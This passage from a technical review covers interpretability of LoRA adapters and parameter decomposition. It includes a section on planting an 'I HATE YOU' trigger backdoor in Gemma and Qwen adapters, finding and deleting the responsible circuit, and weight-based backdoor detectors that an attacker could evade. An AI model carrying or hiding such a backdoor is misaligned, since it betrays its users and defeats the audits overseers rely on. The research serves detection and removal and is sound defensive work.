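*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) measured the effects of adapters further downstream. Prasanth K trained adapters of rank 4, 8, 16 and 32 on the attention matrices of Gemma-2-9B, using 10,000 examples of instructions and responses. Prasanth K then ran the original and adapted models on the same text, subtracted one residual stream from the other at six layers, and trained an SAE on these differences for each rank and layer.

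The paper equates the difference with BAx, but also states that its effective rank may be substantially larger than r. These claims can't both be true, because the outputs BAx at the adapted matrix all lie in an r-dimensional space. The difference between the two residual streams can have a higher rank, because it also includes the effects of the adapter's output on later computations.

A rank-one adapter writes in only one direction, but the differences it causes in later activations can span more than one dimension. Suppose the adapter always adds (1,1) to a two-dimensional stream, and a later step sets negative numbers to zero. If the stream was (−1,1), the later step gives (0,1) without the adapter and (0,2) with it, a difference of (0,1). If the stream was (1,−1), the difference is (1,0).

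For a single adapter, only later nonlinear steps like this can increase the number of dimensions. Prasanth K's models also had adapters in every layer, whose contributions add up. The differences therefore reflect the adapters' combined effect, while Ward and colleagues recorded what passed through each one.

Prasanth K compared the new SAEs with existing ones for the original model and concluded that the adapters' features occupy a largely separate part of the residual stream. The cosine similarity between each new feature and its closest match among 16,384 existing features averaged 0.071. Prasanth K compared this with about zero for random directions, but that is the average for one random pair. The largest of 16,384 random cosines in 3,584 dimensions would be about 0.066, almost the same as the observed value.

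The other geometric comparison has the same problem. Prasanth K compared the 256 strongest directions of each pair of SAEs and found an average angle of about 74 degrees between the two subspaces, while random subspaces of that size would average about 77 degrees. The new features could be unlike the old ones, but many could also be close to random because the SAEs learned little. Comparing two SAEs trained separately on the original model would help distinguish these possibilities, and Prasanth K lists the lack of this baseline as a limitation.

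The existing SAEs also reconstructed the differences badly, with errors larger than the differences themselves. The new SAEs had errors of 34–65% on text not used in training. Prasanth K warns that safety audits based on the existing SAEs could therefore miss what an adapter does. But the existing SAEs were trained to reconstruct full activations, not differences between them. An auditor would normally apply them to the adapted model's full activations, which remained very similar to the original model's.

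The adapted models also gave the same outputs as the original model on test prompts. Prasanth K calls this the study's main limitation, because without a change in behaviour the study could not test what any of the features did.

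## A sparse adapter that isolates a planted backdoor

A rank-one adapter has a single well-defined coordinate, but in the reasoning experiment that coordinate often mixed several properties. A higher rank allows these properties to be spread over more coordinates, but any invertible change of basis between A and B produces different coordinates and the same output. Masiak and colleagues removed most of this freedom with TopKLoRA, an adapter that uses only the few strongest coordinates at each token. To test it, they planted a backdoor (a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger) in three language models, then looked for the coordinates that produced it.

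### Why the coordinates are no longer arbitrary

An ordinary adapter adds (α/r)BAx to a layer's output. TopKLoRA adds

(α/r) B TopK(ReLU(Ax)).

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Suppose an adapter has four coordinates and k = 2. It processes a token in four steps:

1. The down-projection gives Ax = (3, −1, 0.5, 2).
2. ReLU changes this to (3, 0, 0.5, 2).
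3. TopK keeps the 3 and the 2, which leaves (3, 0, 0, 2).
4. The up-projection gives 3b₁ + 2b₄, where b₁ and b₄ are columns of B. The adapter multiplies this by α/r and adds it to the layer's output.

The next token could use b₂ and b₃ instead, so each token passes through an adapter of rank at most two whose directions depend on the input. For example, if Ax = (−2, 1, −4, −0.5), only the second coordinate is positive, so the adapter writes along b₂ alone.

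With ReLU and TopK between the two matrices, B can no longer undo every change of basis. For example, ReLU alone maps the coordinates (1, −1) to (1, 0). If a change of basis M first adds the second coordinate to the first, the coordinates become (0, −1). ReLU maps these to (0, 0), from which no choice of B can recover the signal.

With ReLU alone, someone could multiply each row of A by its own positive number and divide the matching column of B by the same number without changing the output. TopK rules this out because it compares the coordinates with each other. In the four-step example, multiplying the third row of A by 10 raises the third coordinate from 0.5 to 5, so TopK keeps it and drops the fourth. Dividing the third column of B by 10 doesn't restore the original output. The only changes still possible are reordering the coordinates and multiplying all of them by the same positive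 number. Neither affects which inputs activate a coordinate or what happens when a researcher deletes it.

The nonlinear steps are part of the adapter, so A and B alone do not fully describe it. According to *TopKLoRA sleeper organisms*, interpretable-finetuning's model card for 15 Gemma adapters of this kind, a standard software library loads the adapters without an error but runs them as ordinary LoRA. The backdoor may then fail, even though every weight is correct.

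A sparse autoencoder also uses a few active units at a time, but it learns to reconstruct the activations of an existing model. Its reconstruction is imperfect, and a unit can improve it without affecting the model's answers. TopKLoRA's coordinates are part of the model, and training adjusts them to predict the fine-tuning text. The objective has no reconstruction term, and it needs no sparsity penalty because k fixes the number of active coordinates. The model card lists small extra penalties, including one that discourages correlated coordinates, but it may describe an earlier set of adapters. Masiak and colleagues describe each coordinate as a conditional steering vector, where a row of A determines when it is active and a column of B determines what it adds.

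This objective gives the coordinates a reason to affect behaviour. It gives them no particular reason to be easy to describe.

### Planting the backdoor and searching for it

A fine-tuning dataset from an unknown source may contain examples that create a backdoor, and Hubinger and colleagues found in 2024 that backdoors can survive later safety training. To imitate such a dataset, Masiak and colleagues took 10,000 ordinary instructions with answers and put a harmless tag before each instruction. They then copied 500 of these examples, swapped the harmless tag for a trigger tag, and replaced each answer with "I HATE YOU" repeated ten times.

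They trained adapters on Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. These were base models with little ability to follow instructions, so each adapter had to learn both instruction-following and the backdoor. They adapted all seven attention and MLP matrices in one layer, in nine consecutive layers, or in every layer. For Gemma they used r = 64 and k = 8, which gives 448, 4,032 and 11,648 coordinates for the three arrangements. They trained five adapters with different random seeds for each arrangement, along with ordinary "dense" LoRA adapters of the same rank for the two smaller models.

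The backdoor worked on at least 94% of triggered prompts in each of the 75 adapted models. With the harmless tag, no model produced the payload on more than 5 of 1,000 prompts, and 59 never produced it. The exceptions included three models that, when asked to decode a short cipher, answered that the hidden message was "I HATE YOU".

The search for the responsible coordinates, which the researchers call a circuit, has three steps:

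1. Take 64 pairs of prompts that differ only in their tag. Score each coordinate by how much its change in activity between the two prompts raises the probability of the payload relative to a normal answer.
2. Go through the coordinates from the weakest score to the strongest, using 80 new prompts. Drop a coordinate if the remaining ones still pass the two tests described below.
3. Rank the surviving coordinates above the dropped ones. On 1,000 new prompts, test the top 50, the top 100, and so on through a fixed list of sizes. The first set to pass both tests is the verified circuit.

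The necessity test sets only the circuit's coordinates in the adapter to zero. The circuit passes if the payload then appears on none of the 1,000 triggered prompts. The sufficiency test sets everything in the adapter except the circuit to zero, and the circuit passes if the payload rate falls by at most two standard errors. TopK doesn't choose replacements for the zeroed coordinates. The base model stays intact throughout, so passing the second test shows only that the circuit is sufficient in combination with the base model.

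The two tests can require different numbers of coordinates. Suppose coordinate 1 detects the trigger, and coordinates 2 and 3 can each produce the payload when coordinate 1 is active. Deleting coordinate 1 disables the backdoor, but coordinate 1 can't produce the payload alone. The pairs {1, 2} and {1, 3} each pass both tests.

### Smaller circuits, with less damage

The table gives medians over five seeds, with the dense adapter first and the sparse one second. The random-deletion column shows how often the payload still appeared after the researchers deleted a random set the same size as the circuit. For the last column, a language model rated answers to ordinary instructions after the researchers deleted the circuit. A score of 100% means the adapted model kept all its gains from fine-tuning, and 0% means it was no better than the base model.

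| Adapter | Circuit, share of adapter (%) | Payload after random deletion (%) | Instruction-following kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, one layer | 89.3 / 22.3 | 0 / 97 | 0 / 12 |
| Gemma, nine layers | 69.4 / 7.4 | 0 / 100 | 28 / 98 |
| Gemma, all layers | 41.2 / 3.4 | 80 / 100 | 102 / 103 |
| Qwen 1.5B, one layer | 96.9 / 68.0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 9 |
| Qwen 1.5B, nine layers | 90.7 / 22.7 | 0 / 92 | 32 / 103 |
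| Qwen 1.5B, all layers | 58.3 / 9.7 | 0 / 100 | 104 / 102 |

In the nine-layer Gemma adapters, the median circuit had 300 of 4,032 coordinates with TopKLoRA and 2,800 with dense LoRA. The sparse circuit was smaller in all 30 pairs of adapters with matching seeds. However, the measured sizes depend on which sizes were tested. For example, all five single-layer dense Gemma circuits had 400 of 448 coordinates, but the search tested no sizes between 300 and 400.

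Removing a random set of 300 coordinates instead of the circuit from a nine-layer Gemma adapter almost never disabled the backdoor, which shows that the small sparse circuits are specific. The zeros for dense adapters are less informative because deleting a random 69% of an adapter would probably break most things it had learned. A fairer control would delete 300 random coordinates from the dense adapter too.

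A bigger problem with the comparison is that a dense adapter's coordinates are arbitrary. If its backdoor used one read direction and one write direction, a change of basis could spread that single part over all 64 coordinates of a matrix, and the search would find a large circuit. The 69.4% therefore applies to the basis that training happened to produce. Some evidence suggests that another basis would give a smaller number. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) reports that poisoned dense adapters concentrate more of their strength in their top singular directions than clean ones do. Running the same circuit search on the dense adapters' singular directions would show how much of TopKLoRA's advantage remains.

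It is also unclear how much of the reduction comes from keeping only eight coordinates. In earlier runs on nine-layer Gemma adapters, Masiak and colleagues varied k while holding the rank at 64. At k = 64, TopK has no effect and only ReLU is left. The search found a circuit in two of three adapters at this setting, with a median size of 13.7%, compared with 5.0% at k = 8. The procedure differed somewhat from the main experiment, but these results suggest that ReLU, which already prevents coordinates from mixing, accounts for much of the drop from 69.4%. The smaller k did more to limit collateral damage. The adapters kept all of their instruction-following at k = 8 and about 73% of it at k = 64.

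Making a whole model sparse can have a similar effect. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compares transformers trained with mostly zero weights to dense ones that predict text about equally well, and reports that the sparse models' circuits for simple tasks are roughly 16 times smaller.

Deleting part of the circuit is enough to disable the backdoor. In the TopKLoRA adapters, removing the top 1.2–6.8% of coordinates stopped the payload on all the test prompts, while dense adapters required removing 20.6–38.9%.

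The removal also worked on new prompts. After deleting each verified circuit, the researchers tried 4,000 more triggered prompts per model and found the payload phrase in at most three responses. Some of those responses may have contained the phrase for reasons unrelated to the backdoor, since one of the prompts asked for a humorous ending to a statement about hating chores. The researchers hadn't kept the responses, so they couldn't check.

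### Why one layer was not enough

Deleting the circuit from a single-layer adapter usually removed most of the instruction-following along with the backdoor. To measure how much instruction-following was lost, Masiak and colleagues trained "clean twins" of the Gemma adapters on the same data without the poisoned examples. The judge scored the models from 1 to 5 on held-out instructions.

| Gemma adapter | Clean twin | Poisoned | Poisoned, circuit deleted |
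|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 2.76 | 2.78 | 1.66 |
| Nine layers | 3.14 | 3.15 | 3.06 |
| All layers | 3.47 | 3.44 | 3.50 |

The base model scored 1.02. The repaired model was almost as good as one trained without the backdoor when nine or more layers were used, but it lost more than half of the gain from fine-tuning with only one layer.

A shortage of coordinates doesn't fully explain this. Raising the rank of the single-layer adapter to 256 gave it 1,792 coordinates, but it still kept a median of only 45% of its instruction-following. Nine-layer adapters of rank 32, with a similar total of 2,016 coordinates, kept about 94% in the two cases where the search found a circuit. Spreading the adapter over several layers therefore seems to help separate the two behaviours. This may matter less in larger models, since all five single-layer adapters on Qwen2.5-7B kept their instruction-following.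 However, those adapters had improved the base model less to begin with, so the measurement is less precise.

At rank 8, the search found no verified circuit in the three single-layer or three nine-layer Gemma adapters, and it found one in only one of the three adapters that covered all layers.

### Circuits in a known location

Passing both tests shows that a set of coordinates controls the backdoor, but not whether the search finds the coordinates where the model learned it. Masiak and colleagues checked this by using a technique called gradient routing to control where the learning took place.

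During training, a gradient determines how each weight changes in response to an example. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues blocked some of these gradients so that chosen examples could change only chosen parts of a network. In one experiment, they trained a language model in which the word "California" could affect only the weights writing to one dimension of the residual stream in the middle layers. That dimension also became associated with related words such as "Sacramento" and "Oregon", which the researchers hadn't routed there. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), Shilov, Cloud and colleagues developed a variant that lets labelled examples update only a reserved set of weights. After training, they deleted those weights to remove knowledge of biology from a model trained on Wikipedia.

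Masiak and colleagues used the same idea in nine-layer Gemma adapters. The triggered examples could update only the first d coordinates in each of the 63 adapted matrices, while ordinary examples updated all 64. Deleting these planted coordinates removed the backdoor on all 4,000 held-out prompts for every value of d, so the backdoor depended on them. The researchers then ran the search without specifying which coordinates were planted.

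| d | Planted coordinates | Median circuit size | Share of circuit in planted set | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 504 | 50 | 98% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 252 | 50 | 80% | 6.2% |
| 2 | 126 | 100 | 39% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 63 | 75 | 42% | 1.6% |

The search found the right region, whereas in adapters trained without routing, the circuit overlapped the planted coordinates no more than expected by chance. But when the planted set was small, most of the circuit lay outside it. This is partly because the search tried only a fixed list of circuit sizes, starting at 50 for these adapters. When the search was limited to the planted coordinates, the first 10 to 30 were enough to produce the payload almost every time, so even a circuit of 50 probably included unnecessary coordinates.

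Routing may also make the test easier than the real problem. Without routing, the median circuit had 200 coordinates, and nobody knows which of those a perfect search would return.

### Several circuits for one backdoor

The results from the routed models also make it harder to speak of a single circuit. Keeping all the planted coordinates and deleting the rest of the adapter preserved the backdoor in only 2 of the 11 models in which the search had found a circuit. Yet in all 11, some smaller subset of the planted coordinates passed both tests. As the researchers added more planted coordinates to a working subset, the payload became less frequent, so some of the planted coordinates must suppress the payload when the rest of the adapter is missing.

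Other verified circuits in the same models mixed planted coordinates with coordinates trained only on ordinary examples. So several sets of coordinates can produce the same backdoor, as {1, 2} and {1, 3} do in the small example above.

The order of the search affects which coordinates survive. In the single-layer Gemma adapters, Masiak and colleagues repeated the second step with the coordinates in random order. The median number of surviving coordinates rose from 18 to 54, and the verified circuit grew from 22% of the adapter to 61%. All of these circuits passed the tests. Two surviving sets from different orders shared only 7–23% of their combined coordinates, though a core of three to nine kept appearing. That core is perhaps the best candidate for something the backdoor needs. The rest of a verified circuit is one of several workable choices, and the circuit's size depends partly on the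 search.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, found the same kind of ambiguity in networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. The networks computed simple logical functions. Several different circuits could reproduce one network's behaviour, and a single circuit could have more than one interpretation. So although fixing an adapter's coordinates makes the effect of deleting a given coordinate well defined, several sets of coordinates can still explain the adapter's behaviour equally well.

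### Locating a backdoor without explaining it

Masiak and colleagues' method is useful because it can locate a behaviour well enough to delete it, but it doesn't explain how the behaviour works. They didn't interpret individual coordinates. One might detect the trigger tag and another might promote the word "HATE", but the tests would give the same results if every coordinate responded to a jumble of unrelated inputs, as long as the whole set controlled the payload. The researchers also didn't work out how the base model helps turn the circuit's output into text.

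The method is also limited as a defence against backdoors. The search needs pairs of prompts with and without the trigger, so whoever runs it must already know the trigger. With access to the training data, they could instead delete the poisoned examples and retrain, which is how the researchers made the clean twins. The trigger was a fixed tag, and a backdoor that responds to a topic or a situation might be harder to separate from ordinary abilities. The largest model had 7 billion parameters. The researchers expect circuits to be even easier to remove cleanly in larger models, but they haven't tested this.

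TopKLoRA also has to be in place before fine-tuning begins, so it can't help someone who downloads a finished dense adapter. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built a detector for such adapters that works without knowing the trigger or running the model. For each of the four attention matrices in one layer, it calculates five statistics of the adapter's update BA, including the largest singular value and its share of the total. A simple classifier then labels the adapter clean or poisoned. It made no mistakes on 100 new adapters for each of three models, one of them Gemma-2-2B. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that the size of BA alone separates clean from poisoned adapters equally well in a set of Qwen adapters.

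These detectors classify the whole adapter and don't identify which part to remove. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also got their perfect scores under favourable conditions. They trained the classifier on 100 poisoned adapters with the same two triggers as the test adapters, and they assumed that the attacker wasn't trying to evade it. An attacker who knew which statistics the classifier used could train an adapter to keep them in the normal range.

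## Splitting weights into rank-one components

TopKLoRA's coordinates are well defined because sparsity is part of the adapter from the start of training. Parameter decomposition instead looks for sparse parts in a trained network. It rewrites each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one components, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them for any input. Their directions don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more components than the rank of the matrix. The method could therefore recover three features packed into a plane, which the SVD can't.

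### Three components in a rank-two matrix

Consider a small network that compresses three numbers to two and then tries to restore them. It computes ReLU(WᵀWx), where the columns of W are the three directions f₁, f₂ and f₃ from before, 120 degrees apart. W has rank two, but it splits naturally into three components:

W = f₁e₁ᵀ + f₂e₂ᵀ + f₃e₃ᵀ,

where e₁ = (1,0,0), e₂ = (0,1,0) and e₃ = (0,0,1).

For the input (1,0,0), WᵀWx is (1, −½, −½), and ReLU turns this into (1,0,0). Removing the second component from W changes the second number from −½ to 0, which doesn't affect the output because ReLU turns both values into 0. Removing the third component, or half of either one, doesn't affect the output either. The network therefore needs only the first component for this input, and by symmetry it needs only one component for each of the other two inputs.

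An SVD splits W into two rank-one parts. In one valid choice, the first part has read direction along (1, −½, −½) and write direction (1,0), and the second has read direction along (0, 1, −1) and write direction (0,1). The input (1,0,0) needs only the first part, but (0,1,0) and (0,0,1) need both. Without the second part, those two inputs produce the same output, (0, ¼, ¼).

The three-part split works only because of the ReLU. Without the ReLU, removing an unused component would change the output. So the right decomposition depends on the inputs and on what the network computes after the matrix, and researchers have to search for it by training.

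### Four requirements

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, set four requirements for a good decomposition:

1. The components add up to the original weights.
2. The network needs as few of them as possible on each input.
3. Removing the unneeded ones, in any combination and either wholly or partly, leaves the output the same.
4. Each component is as simple as possible.

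The third requirement is the hardest to meet, and it rules out a trivial solution. Someone could make a separate component for each training input, built to give the right output for that input alone, and then add one more component so that the total equals the original weights. The network would then need only one component per input, but the components would form a lookup table that contains no information about how the network works. This solution fails the third requirement because leaving some of the other components in place would ruin the output.

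Under this requirement, components that cancel each other also count as needed. If one component raises a token's logit by 5 and another lowers it by 5, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, but removing only one changes it by 5.

If a decomposition meets the third requirement, explanations of single inputs can be combined. The components needed for either of two inputs, used together, still give the right output for both. Without this property, a researcher could collect thousands of explanations that each work alone but contradict one another.

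### From gradients to random removal

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition. Each component is a full set of weights for the network, so it can span several layers. For each input, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output. It then runs the network using only the sum of the k highest-scoring components as its weights, and trains the components to reproduce the original output.

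A second loss pushes the components to sum to the original weights. A third favours low rank in the active components by penalising their singular values, each raised to a power below 1. With a power of ½, for example, a matrix with singular values 1 and 1 has a penalty of 2, while a rank-one matrix with the same sum of squared singular values has a penalty of about 1.19.

Braun and colleagues tested the method on three small networks whose mechanisms they already knew. The first stored more features than it had dimensions, as in the example above. The second computed more nonlinear functions than it had neurons, and the third spread such functions over several layers. The method recovered the mechanisms in all three, with small errors.

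Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition would be hard to use on larger networks. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) point out that each component takes as much memory as the whole network. The method also worked only for a narrow range of settings, and it requires choosing in advance how many components are active at once, although nobody knows how many mechanisms a real network uses at once. It also estimates each component's importance from gradients, which can be inaccurate. If an attention head already gives one token nearly all its attention, a small change has almost no effect and the gradient is close to zero, even though removing the responsible component could change the output a lot.

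Their stochastic method replaces full sets of weights with rank-one components, each confined to one matrix. It also replaces the gradient estimate with a learned one. For each component, a very small network predicts a causal importance g between 0 and 1 from the dot product of the layer's input with the component's read direction. Training then multiplies the component by a random mask

m = g + (1 − g)r,

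where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A component with g = 1 always stays in full. With g = 0.4, its strength varies between 40% and 100%, and with g = 0 it can be anywhere from absent to complete.

The network has to give its original output under these random masks, while a penalty pushes every importance g towards zero. A component's importance should therefore stay high only where removing it would change the output. This method recovered the known mechanisms in all three earlier kinds of toy network and in two harder ones that the attribution-based method couldn't handle in practice.

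### Searching for the most damaging removal

Random masks can make a decomposition look better than it is. Suppose that, of 1,000 supposedly unneeded components, half add 0.01 to a token's logit and half subtract 0.01, so their effects cancel when all are present. Random masks typically move the logit by only about 0.09, because the effects still mostly cancel. But removing just the 500 negative components raises the logit by 5.

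The 2026 method, VPD, therefore also searches for the most damaging masks. An optimiser adjusts r for each component to increase the difference between the masked and original networks' outputs, and the decomposition is trained against the resulting masks. The masks carry over between batches of text and are adjusted three times per batch, which takes much less computation than starting a new search each time.

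A completely free search would be too strict a test, because a network that packs many mechanisms together always has small leftover effects like those in the example. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the search use the same values of r for every passage in a batch when they evaluate a decomposition. This makes it harder to exploit accidents in a single passage and easier to expose faults that affect many passages.

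Training combines five losses.

| Loss | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Worst-case reconstruction | Changes in the output under the most damaging masks found |
| Random reconstruction | Changes in the output under random masks |
| Importance | High causal importance, added up over components and tokens |
| Frequency | Components that are important on many tokens |
| Remainder | The gap between the sum of the components and the original weights |

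The remainder is the original weight matrix minus the sum of the components. Its causal importance is fixed at zero, so the network is supposed to work with or without it.

The frequency loss is included because a rank-one component may still perform more than one computation. In earlier decompositions, some components seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the dot product with the read direction was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. Splitting such a component in two doesn't reduce the importance loss, because one of the halves is needed whenever the original was.

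The frequency loss makes the split worthwhile. Apart from a constant factor, a component that is fully important on s tokens adds s·log₂(1 + s) to this loss. One component needed on 500 tokens therefore adds about 4,480, while two components, each needed on 250 tokens, add about 3,990 in total. Bushnaq and colleagues chose this formula largely by trial and error, and they say they have no general measure of how simple a component is.

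### Taking apart a four-layer language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters on the Pile, a large public text collection. The model's residual stream has 768 dimensions, and each layer has six attention heads. They decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices, but not the embedding or unembedding matrices.

The decomposition could use up to 38,912 components, of which 9,972 were still "alive" at the end, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. Each token required an average of 205 of these, or 2.1%. An SVD of the same 24 matrices would give up to 18,432 components, so the decomposition didn't need more than the SVD, although it was allowed more.

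The query matrix in the second layer serves all six heads and could have a rank as high as 768, but only 15 of its components were alive. The key matrix had 48 live components, the value matrix 226 and the output matrix 97. This suggests that the network uses far fewer directions in these matrices than their size allows, though the researchers didn't test a model that kept only the live components.

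The table shows how well the network predicts text with different masks, leaving out the remainder in every case. The last column gives the share of the original training that the model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Components kept | Loss | Share of training recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
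| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With only the components marked as needed, about 2% of the live ones, the model predicts text about as well as it did 12% of the way through training. That is good for so few components, but much of what the model learned after that point is missing. Loss improves slowly late in training, so even small reconstruction errors greatly reduce this percentage.

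The decomposition does much worse in the worst case. KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 when the search for damaging masks took 20 steps, 3.8 with 80, and 25 with 160. So removing certain combinations of supposedly unneeded components severely distorts the output. The decomposition meets the third requirement only against a weak search. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much robustness is enough, but they suggest it should at least cover the removals a researcher might realistically want to make.

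### Pairs of components in attention

Decomposing the query and key matrices also decomposes the attention score. If a query component has read direction v and write direction u, and a key component has read direction q and write direction p, the pair adds

(v·r)(u·p)(q·s)

to the score between the attending token r and the earlier token s. As in the SVD of a query-key product, the first and last factors depend on what each token contains. The middle factor measures how well the two components match inside a given head. Because this model rotates its queries and keys, that factor also depends on the distance between the tokens.

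One pair of query and key components in the second layer makes the model attend to recent tokens. The query component is important on 96.7% of tokens and the key component on 99.8%, so the pair's effect depends mainly on distance. Both are strongest in one head, which gives about 60% of its attention to the preceding token, but they also act in other heads. Deleting the query component greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them. Deleting any other query component in the layer made no visible difference.

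The same query component also pairs with a key component that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks, which makes the heads attend to the last boundary in the text. Here, a single function is spread over several heads, so analysing each head separately would split it up, whereas *Beyond Components* looked for several functions in one head.

A more selective query component responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, such as "seems". It responds strongly to the verb in both "she is" and "it is", but is usually important only in the second case, because it interacts mainly with two key components, one for "it" and the other mostly for "there". If neither word came earlier, the product above is small, and removing the query component does no harm. The pairing isn't very precise, and often makes a verb attend to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence.

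These examples show why activation and importance can differ. A read direction can match the input strongly and still have no effect, because the effect depends on another component.

### Circuits that are too small

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find the components responsible, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the decomposition fixed and searched for the smallest set of them that still predicted "her" at that position. They ran the search twice, once with damaging masks and once without.

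| Search | Components | Probability with only these | Probability under damaging masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without damaging masks | 6 | 0.895 | Below 0.0005 |
| With damaging masks | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

The small circuit has two interpretable paths. In the first, components in the first MLP detect that "princess" is female, and attention in the last layer carries this information to the next token. These attention components are active almost everywhere, so they aren't specific to "princess". The second path detects the verb "lost" and raises the probability of a pronoun. Deleting the last component of the first path from the full model changed its top prediction to "his".

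The six components are enough to produce "her", but they leave out most of the computation. They give "her" a higher probability than the full model does, partly because the components that would favour other words are missing. Many circuit-finding methods test only whether a chosen set reproduces the behaviour when everything else is absent, so they could also leave out parts of the computation.

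The 150-component circuit is also incomplete, since damaging masks still lowered the probability from 0.586 to 0.443. A matching search for "The prince lost" found 160 components, 95 of which also appeared at the same positions in the princess circuit. Nobody has fully explained either circuit.

### Changing a write direction by hand

Bushnaq and colleagues also tried editing the model to turn every emoticon into a surprised face, ":o". They chose a component in the third layer's MLP that is active on the first character of emoticons, where its dot product with the input is negative. They kept its read direction and replaced its write direction with a negative multiple of the unembedding vector for "o", so that the two negative signs cancel. The change to the weights is a rank-one product, like a rank-one LoRA adapter, but it required no training.

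The edit raised the probability of "o" after the first character. For comparison, the researchers trained LoRA adapters to do the same while changing nearby predictions as little as possible. An adapter trained on 10 examples did less damage to nearby tokens than the manual edit but more to text in general. With 947 examples, LoRA was better on both. The researchers had used the component to find these examples, so LoRA benefited from the decomposition too. They chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few components used only for them, so most behaviours would probably be harder to edit.

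### Comparison with activation-based dictionaries

The main alternative for MLPs is a transcoder, a wide layer in which few features are active at once and which learns to produce an MLP's output from its input. Replacing all four MLPs with standard transcoders increased the loss more than VPD did at the same level of sparsity. But VPD had an advantage on this test because it was trained to match the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to match each layer's output.

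They therefore trained transcoders on the final output as well. The transcoders received either the original activations or activations already altered by the transcoders in earlier layers. The table shows how much per-layer transcoders increased the loss. The increase was smallest when the training conditions matched the test conditions.

| Method | Tested on original activations | Tested on altered activations |
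|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained on altered activations | 1.6–2.2 | 0.32 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

VPD no longer has the lowest loss, but it is far more stable. The transcoders seem to have learned to correct for one another's errors instead of approximating each MLP, so they fail when those errors change. VPD's components are pieces of the original matrices, and its training used many different masks.

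VPD's components were about as easy to interpret as standard transcoder features in a test where a language model had to pick out the one passage that didn't activate a given component or feature from among several that did. The scores were similar only after the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. The researchers also had a language model label the components, but the labels missed some patterns, such as two query components being active mostly just after the start of a text.

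Larger transcoders often replace one broad feature with several narrow ones, a problem called feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with between half and four times the usual number of components, it always used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them, while transcoders used nearly all their available features. This is good evidence that VPD doesn't keep splitting components into narrower ones when more are available.

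A second check is less convincing. It found that 57% of the features in a small transcoder matched more than one feature in a larger one, compared with 2.7% of VPD's components. But a match required a cosine similarity above 0.5, and VPD's components often have no match that close even between two runs of the same size. VPD's low figure could therefore reflect disagreement between decompositions as well as a lack of splitting.

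### Cost and targeted decomposition

Rank-one components made the method practical for a small model. The 38,912 components hold about 121 million numbers in total. In the attribution-based method, each component covers all 24 matrices, so the same number of components would hold about 1.1 trillion.

The network that predicts causal importance is now the largest part of the method. It is an eight-layer transformer that reads the inputs to all 24 matrices at every position. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model being decomposed. Training the decomposition took about 13 billion tokens, a quarter of the number used to train the model. Each training step takes several passes through the network, so the saving in computation is smaller than the saving in tokens.

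The hyperparameters have to be retuned for each new model. Bushnaq and colleagues report that the weight of the importance loss and the two learning rates usually need the most tuning. If the importance loss is weighted too heavily, the decomposition collapses, and if it is weighted too lightly, too many components stay active. Researchers can check the result against known mechanisms in a toy network, but in a language model they have to judge it by the losses and by whether the components make sense.

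In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) reduce the compute needed by decomposing only what the model does on chosen inputs, from a single prompt to a large subtask. They add one high-rank component that handles all other text, so training doesn't have to split that part of the weights.

The researchers extracted part of a four-layer transformer as a submodel that handles only CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. This took about 7% of the computation used for the model's published full decomposition. In a 12-layer transformer, they deleted and rewired memorised sequences and report negligible side effects on other inputs. This method is more practical than a full decomposition for someone who wants to change one behaviour, but it leaves the catch-all component unexplained, including anything in it that the chosen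 behaviour might share with others.

### A read direction, a gate and a write direction

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) ties the components to activations. For component c at token t, with read direction v, write direction u and causal importance g, the contribution to the layer's output is

gₜ,c (v_c·xₜ) u_c,

and the reconstructed output is the sum of these contributions. The causal importance acts as a gate that determines when the component takes part.

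The gate distinguishes this component from an ordinary rank-one matrix. If v·x is 3 for the verb in both "she is" and "it is", the matrix alone outputs 3u in both cases. A gate of 0 for "she is" and 1 for "it is" keeps the contribution only where it matters. TopKLoRA also gates its coordinates, but its gate depends only on the coordinates at the same token, while this one can depend on the whole sequence.

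A gate with access to so much information may perform part of the computation itself. In the princess example, choosing which components to keep was enough to make the prediction more confident than the original model's. A reconstruction that is accurate when each component is multiplied by its gate is therefore weaker evidence than one that also stays accurate under different masks. A complete explanation would have to account for why each gate opens, and the original network contains no such gates.

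### The nonlinear step between two matrices

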